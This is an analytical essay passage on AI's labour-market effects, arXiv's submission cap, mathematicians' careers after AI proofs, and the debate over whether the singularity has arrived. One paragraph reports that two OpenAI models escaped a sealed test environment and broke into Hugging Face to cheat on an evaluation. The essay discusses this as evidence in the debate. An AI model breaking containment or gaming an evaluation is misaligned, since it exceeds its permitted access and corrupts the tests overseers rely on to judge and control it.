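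Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since the Danish results stop about two years after ChatGPT's release and the American ones continue until June 2026. But the payroll data already showed a 13-point gap by 2024, so timing can't explain all of it.

The studies also make different comparisons. Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences, which compares how outcomes changed in an affected group with how they changed in a similar but less affected group. If AI reduces demand for an entire occupation, workplaces that ignore AI lose jobs too, and comparing them with adopters would miss that loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, which captures such losses but also any other changes in office work. The true effect could well lie between the two results. The American Community Survey, which covers the whole United States over roughly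 the same years as the Danish study, gives a result closer to the Danish one than to the payroll data.

### Call centres at home and abroad

Call centres seem an obvious place to look for abrupt change, because chatbots can answer routine questions. Major American companies have cut thousands of customer support jobs at home, but call centre employment in the Philippines nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. That is about 8% growth a year, but a nine-year average can't show whether growth slowed after ChatGPT came out.

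Economists have suggested that AI might create such jobs by making a service cheaper to provide, since companies may then buy so much more of it that they need more workers in total. AI can also make it easier to hire abroad. Fortune (2026) cites earlier research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%, and the economist Emma Harrington thinks something similar may now be happening with labour. The sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky suggests more simply that AI may not yet be good enough to replace the workers.

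Moving jobs abroad could also explain some of the American cuts, because a job that moves from Ohio to Manila is subtracted from the American figures and added to the Philippine ones. So the cuts alone don't show that AI is replacing call centre workers. A fall in the number of call centre jobs worldwide would be better evidence.

### A preprint server runs short of moderators

Research publishing shows a clearer change than any of the employment data. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives monthly submissions to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before a journal has reviewed them.

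| Month | Submissions | Average growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 9.6% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

At the earlier growth rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, so the actual number was 63% above trend. By AI Impacts' method, submissions grew as much in two years as the earlier trend would have produced in a little over seven, which puts them about five years ahead. This is less than the ten years the group requires for a moderate discontinuity. The increase looks more like the effect of the printing press, which changed the growth rate of book output. Three months of data can't show exactly when the change began.

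AI tools probably account for much of the increase, but interest in AI as a subject has grown too. Submissions to arXiv's AI category rose more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi (2026), and many of those authors would presumably have written papers without a chatbot's help. The number of discoveries has not necessarily grown in proportion to the number of papers. Gault (2026) reports that moderators see more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of researchers splitting one study into several articles.

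Archives have already changed their rules in response to the flood of papers. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month and three papers under consideration at a time, and rejected papers count towards the monthly limit. Its earlier changes were narrower. In late 2025 it restricted review articles and position papers in computer science, in January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work. Cohen (2026) explains that SocArXiv, a similar archive for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 while its staff wrote a policy.

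A gradual rise in submissions can force an abrupt change like this because volunteers can check only so many papers. Suppose arXiv's moderators can handle 35,000 papers a month. If 34,000 arrive, nobody waits long. If 36,000 arrive, the backlog grows by 1,000 every month, and after a year a new paper waits about ten days. The delay keeps growing until arXiv finds more moderators or accepts fewer papers. This is a local threshold in a strict sense because it depends on one variable reaching a specific level, even though outsiders don't know the exact level.

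Avasthi objects to the cap because the amount of science that enters the record now depends on how much time moderators have. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools, so this threshold could also be reversible.

### Early-career mathematicians

Mathematicians face a flood of papers too, but they also face AI that can do much of their research. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November after about six weeks of work. The article reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checked code and that people had not yet worked out how the argument goes.

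Shortly before this, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. They asked respondents whether their chance of staying in academic mathematics had risen or fallen "over the last couple of months". Romero (2026) reports in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that about 70% said it had fallen and 9% said it had risen. About 77% felt less motivated to do research.

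Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 81% of respondents had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% of those, or about 6% of all respondents, had decided to do so.

Nobody had asked the same question before, so the survey relies on respondents' own judgement of the change, and their mood in September may have affected how they remembered July. The survey also began as a questionnaire in one department and spread from there, so worried people may have been more likely to answer it. On the other hand, almost everyone answered before the Riemann proof and before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October, so the answers might be gloomier if the survey were repeated now.

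The evidence that mathematicians work differently is stronger than the evidence that they will leave. Among respondents who described how they use AI, 54% had used it to prove specific results and 13% to generate complete proofs. More than half of those who use AI in research don't like doing so, yet over 60% pay for it themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month. DeepTech attributes this mainly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish.

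If that is right, mathematicians' use of AI depends heavily on what their colleagues do. That would make a tipping point like the one in Centola and colleagues' naming game more plausible in mathematics than in an ordinary office. Some respondents have also stopped talking about unfinished work because they fear a colleague will use AI to solve the problem first. This secrecy can spread the same way, since sharing is riskier when others don't share.

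Etingof and Gerovitch argue that mathematicians could not return to their old practices even if AI stopped improving today. They want universities to base hiring less on published papers and more on talks, discussion and oral examinations. *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026) describes a similar debate about research norms at MIT in November, including the future of "AI vegans", mathematicians who refuse to use AI.

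### What would show local thresholds spreading?

| Case | Has it crossed a local threshold? | What would show it spreading |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in general | No sign of it | The share of executives who report an effect on jobs rises well above one in ten |
| Young workers in exposed jobs | Plausibly, in American white-collar industries; AI's role is uncertain | Losses among workers over 35, or more layoffs |
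| Call centres | Unclear: American companies have cut jobs, but Philippine employment grew between 2016 and 2025 | Employment also falls in the Philippines |
| Research publishing | Yes, in the moderators' capacity | Journals and research funders also ration submissions |
| Mathematics | Probably, in how people work; not yet in how many stay | Fewer people start or finish doctorates, and researchers in other fields report the same |

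The employment gap should spread somewhat to older workers as those already affected age, even if AI affects nobody new. Someone who failed to find an AI-exposed job at 24 in 2023 is 27 in 2026 and may still not have one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate a gap of 5 to 7 percentage points for people aged 26 to 30, depending on the sample, and ageing could explain part of it. A gap among people over 35 would be stronger evidence that AI is affecting more workers, because most of them started their careers long before ChatGPT. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes employment by age and exposure every month, so any such gap should become visible fairly soon.

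The cases above also attracted attention because they looked dramatic. Among hundreds of occupations and institutions, some will depart from their trends for reasons unrelated to AI. A fairer test would choose 100 in advance and count how many fall outside the range that their earlier trends predict. With a 95% range, about five would do so by chance. If the count rose from ten to thirty within a few years, and those most exposed to AI left their ranges first, that would be good evidence that local thresholds were spreading.

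Many abrupt local changes can add up to a gradual change in society. If 100 such changes each happened overnight, but at different times over 20 years, there would be about five a year, and society would seem to change smoothly. For society to change abruptly, many of them would have to happen at once, or each would have to set off the next. Such a chain could start in academic research. When AI makes papers easy to write, hiring committees learn less about the author from them, so universities have a reason to hire in other ways, and students have to decide whether the career is still worth the risk. arXiv has already changed its rules, but the new hiring methods are still mostly proposals, and most of the young mathematicians who have thought about leaving haven't yet decided to.

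## What are the arguments over whether the singularity has arrived?

The heads of the leading AI companies say a change much larger than arXiv's cap on submissions is under way. They disagree about how far it has gone, and most haven't said how anyone could check.

### What the company heads said

In June 2025, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He defined neither term. He cited scientists who said AI had made them two or three times as productive, and the use of AI in AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also expected systems that could work out new insights to arrive in 2026, and this year's results in mathematics have proved him right.

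On a podcast in July 2026, he said "We are now, like, in the singularity" and "This is the moment", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. He again gave no definition. He had written in the 2025 essay that the singularity happens "bit by bit", which makes it hard to name a day when his claim would have been false.

Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, had been saying the same since January. According to LaPresse (2026), he told a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he described as a point of no return at which AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence. His own forecast doesn't fit this definition, because later that month he said in Davos that AI "smarter than any human" might exist by the end of the year, and by the end of 2027 at the latest, as quoted in The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that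 on 31 January he wrote "Just the very early stages of the singularity" in response to a social network for AI agents.

Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes what he wrote in July: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." Being superhuman at "many things" is a lower standard than the one he set in January.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, closed a Google conference in May 2026 by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he takes the term to mean "the era that we're in", which makes the claim true almost automatically. His evidence was that AI agents were starting to work and that AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics. But Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he also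 said AI had so far achieved only "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers more productive. He still expected AGI around 2030.

Axios notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "the AI exponential". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he used "the Singularity" for a world that AI transforms within seconds or days, and rejected that idea because hardware takes time to build and biological experiments take time to run. He expects what he calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work alone on tasks that take weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

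In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cites more than a decade of evidence for scaling laws, which predict how AI's abilities grow with computing power. He thinks powerful AI is likely if these laws hold for another year or two. His claim is the easiest of the four to test. He doesn't say that anyone has reached the threshold yet.

### The case for arrival

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are better evidence that the singularity has arrived than any of these remarks. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, each solving a well-known open problem. On 20 November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed.

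Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI posted separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP within hours of each other. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, a conjecture about which problems computers can solve efficiently. In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, Bauschard (2026) points out that in August Claude had only improved a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. The full proof came three months later.

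Few people expected AI to prove the Riemann Hypothesis this soon. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at a dinner whether AI would still need several more years to prove it. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore, and the next morning he woke up to the news that AI had apparently done it.

We don't have to take Anthropic's word for the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, because independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day using several programs that check proofs written in the language Lean (Kai Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). They also checked that the formal statement matches the hypothesis, but none of this explains why the proof works (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

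The result is also hard to dismiss as a lucky choice of problem. AI companies can try thousands of open problems and announce the ones that turn out to be easy for AI. But Yudkowsky says that for three decades people had named this problem in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He thinks the methods should make AI good at "anything you can definitely test", including parts of AI research. He compares the proof to a company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. The uranium isn't weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce uranium that is.

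Another argument that the singularity has arrived is that AI now speeds up its own development. Amodei reports that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies, and METR's best guess is that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Bauschard argues that AI now produces new knowledge, some of which helps to build better AI, and that this feedback loop is what "singularity" always meant.

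The mathematics supports the loop less than it first seems to. Bauschard gives the example of an OpenAI proof about multiplying matrices, the basic operation in modern AI. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and the proof lowers the best known upper limit on ω from about 2.37 to 2.25. For n = 10,000, this would cut the work by a factor of about 3 (10,000^0.12) if the old and new methods had equal overheads. But computers don't use the recent record-setting methods, because their overheads outweigh the savings for matrices of any realistic size. METR's assessment is therefore much better evidence of a loop than the proofs are.

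### Do superhuman results meet any definition?

The reporter Carl Franzen writes in VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", although people still set the research agenda and have to make sense of the results. He doesn't say what the threshold is. The table compares the evidence with definitions that specify a threshold.

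| Definition | What fits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ulam: human affairs can't continue as before | Upheaval in mathematics | Most of work, government and family life continues |
| Good: machines surpass every intellectual activity and design better machines | Superhuman results in mathematics; AI helps to build its successors | Many other activities; design without human direction |
| Vinge: a superhuman mind makes old models of the world useless | Radical ideas spread within months in mathematics, one of his early signs | Forecasts of most other things still work |
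| Kurzweil: people merge with AI | Nothing so far | The merger |
| Chalmers: AI+ leads to AI++ | Part of AI+ | AI that is more intelligent overall than the most intelligent person |
| Amodei: powerful AI | Proofs of unsolved theorems; long periods of independent work | Nobel-level skill across most fields |

None of these definitions is fully met. Weaker definitions, which require only one superhuman ability or only the start of a loop, are met. But requiring only one superhuman ability would have placed the singularity in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.

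In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the point at which AI visibly outdid them at what may be the hardest kind of thinking. That may be right, but tasks that are hard for people aren't always hard for machines. In a Stanford conversation introduced by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled that Kasparov's brain had impressed him more than Deep Blue, because Kasparov could also speak five languages and drive a car. The comparison with Deep Blue is limited, since it could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and drafts contracts.

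### Marcus's ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology, complains in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knows, none of the company heads has defined the term. This is right about Altman, but less so about Musk, whose definition has not been met, and Hassabis, whose definition is nearly empty. Marcus then goes through several definitions himself, arguing that people haven't merged with machines, there is no age of abundance, and anyone who wants to turn AI off still can. He adds that employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI are quietly hiring again.

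To judge whether AI meets Good's definition, Marcus uses ten tasks from a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They include writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, drafting persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. Marcus thought AI could do at most two of them.

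He made that count in the summer, before the November proofs, and he had a bet on the list he was judging. A new count might be higher, especially if a proof of the Riemann hypothesis qualifies as a Nobel-calibre discovery. But one more success wouldn't bring the total near ten, and Good's definition requires all ten. The list is less useful for judging whether a feedback loop has begun, because AI doesn't need to write good screenplays to improve AI.

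Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but argues that it isn't AGI, because AGI wouldn't have needed an exceptional mathematician to guide it. The guidance was extensive, which is a good reason not to credit Claude alone, but it doesn't show that AI always needs such help. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine article that Torres summarises. Bauschard reports that Google posted six papers by its AI agents in one day and says people contributed only the initial prompt to each, though no outside expert had checked them by late November.

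Both sides also cite an incident in July, when two OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Musk named such break-ins among his reasons for saying the singularity had arrived. Marcus replies that a person at OpenAI launched the test and that ordinary safeguards would have prevented the breach. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, points out that the models were still pursuing a task that people had set, and that OpenAI could shut them down. The critics are right that the models were not pursuing goals of their own. Poor security explains why the models could get out, but the skill they used once outside is still evidence of what they can do.

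### Does every moment on an exponential look critical?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that, from any point on an exponential curve, the future looks "impossibly steep" and the past "irrelevantly flat". If a quantity doubles every year, for example, the coming year always adds as much as the total so far. The feeling of living at a turning point is therefore no evidence of one, because people could have it in any year.

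Altman made almost the same observation in 2025, when he wrote that the curve of progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". If progress does follow one smooth curve, as he claims, how steep it looks can't show that 2026 is different from 2016.

Seth's argument doesn't cover a change in the growth rate itself. If the doubling time halves, that is a real change, and researchers can measure it as it happens. METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence of this kind, though it doesn't show that the acceleration will continue.

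Seth also thinks people will recognise the singularity only in hindsight. Hassabis seems to agree, since he told a Stanford audience that in ten years people will realise this period was the foothills. If they are right, nobody can yet confirm Altman's claim or confidently rule out that the singularity has begun.

Seth does rule out that people are already in the singularity, but for a different reason. He says that it "has got to be good at everything and change everything", whereas AI is still poor at common sense and at acting in the physical world. Tests from the summer support his point that AI's abilities are uneven. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of unfamiliar visual puzzles, the best model scored 30.2% in July, while people generally score close to 100%. But a singularity that had changed everything would be obvious, so hindsight must be needed to recognize its beginning. Musk and Hassabis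 claimed to see that beginning in their more cautious statements.

### Is AI just another tool for making tools?

Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, accepts that AI is slowly taking over the work of improving AI. He mentions that OpenAI and a professor at University College London used AI agents to rewrite the networking software for OpenAI's data centres. But he told Live Science that people have used existing tools to build better ones since "the flint and iron age", and that programmers have long done so with compilers and debuggers.

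This is a fair reply to the claim that an intelligence explosion must be under way because AI helps to build AI. Whether this feedback loop is new depends on how much work it leaves for people, because that work limits the speed of the whole job. Even with a perfect compiler, programmers would still have to decide what to write. People would stop limiting the speed only if tools did all the work, and even then computing power and the time that experiments take would limit it.

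AI differs from a compiler in that developers are trying to automate every step, including the choice of what to try next. They haven't succeeded; Axios reported in August that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure. Crowcroft's comparison therefore fits the present better than a future in which AI leaves people almost nothing to do.

Riemer and Peter go further and argue that today's AI can't make itself smarter at all. A model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, are fixed after training. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so, and a better model requires another training run, with new data and thousands of chips. But Good's argument only requires a machine to design a better successor, not to rewrite itself while running, and that could happen through ordinary training runs. Their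 more relevant objection is that people still start and direct each run.

### What do commercial motives show?

Crowcroft thinks that Musk, OpenAI and Anthropic are "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". Live Science also cites the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who argue that the idea of conscious machines is a tactic for selling AI products. Musk, for example, made his January remarks as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. Electrek (2026) notes that in 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026, and argues that he uses AI claims to tie Tesla to the AI boom while its car sales fall. Hassabis, however, told Axios that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" words so that governments and economists would prepare.

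A motive to exaggerate is a reason not to take someone's word, but it doesn't make the claim false. The best response is to give more weight to evidence that doesn't depend on trust. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can check the Riemann proof, whoever profits from it. Outsiders can't similarly check a company's statement that AI has doubled its researchers' productivity, so the motive matters much more there. Musk's missed dates are a good reason to discount his forecasts, but they are little reason to discount Hassabis's.

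### Do people and institutions set the pace?

Kapoor and colleagues argue that society might not change as fast as AI does, even if AI starts to improve itself rapidly. They call AI transformative but expect people and organisations to set the pace of its effects.

Kapoor and colleagues place this view on a chart with two axes, one for how seriously a person takes AI's potential and one for how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. People who see only the potential expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI company heads in this group, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who want to slow AI down because they also expect its effects to depend only on its capability. People who see only the obstacles treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously and find out which obstacles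 could safely be removed.

Amodei only partly fits the first group. In 2024 he listed several limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of experiments, missing data, laws and people's habits. He differs from Kapoor and colleagues mainly in expecting AI to find ways around many of these limits over time.

Medicine shows how much the obstacles can matter. Amodei puts the typical time for a drug to pass through the regulatory pipeline at seven to eight years. Suppose discovering a drug takes another five years, for a total of 12.5. If AI made discovery ten times as fast, the total would fall to 8 years, and patients would get new drugs only about 1.6 times as fast. Halving the regulatory stage without AI would reduce the total nearly as much, to 8.75 years.

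The main mechanism is the same as in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They called AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are normal, and did not mean that it was unimportant. They were objecting to the treatment of AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent. The 2026 view puts less weight on that question. Kapoor and colleagues say they take recursive self-improvement seriously and want to test for it. They also argue that institutions need serious reform as well as time to adapt.

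This makes the newer view harder to refute with evidence about capability. The Riemann proof barely affects it, because Kapoor and colleagues already expected rapid progress on tasks whose answers are easy to check. They see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the AI agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. If reviewers started to accept the papers, the chasm would be closing, and a fast feedback loop would become more likely.

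Even that wouldn't refute their claim about society, because AI could do excellent research while hospitals and ministries changed as slowly as ever. The claim would be doubtful if large effects regularly followed new capabilities within months in fields with strict rules and complicated organisations, before those organisations had been reformed. Companies run almost entirely by AI might cause this by replacing existing firms instead of waiting for them to adapt. Mathematics is only a weak counterexample, since a proof needs no clinical trial, factory or licence.

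Kapoor and colleagues also risk explaining every disappointment by an obstacle found afterwards. To avoid this, they could name an obstacle in advance and predict what will happen once it is removed. For example, they could predict that new treatments will arrive much sooner if regulators accept computer simulations in place of some drug trials. If regulators did so and treatments arrived no sooner, either the obstacle was the wrong one or AI was less useful for medicine than they thought.
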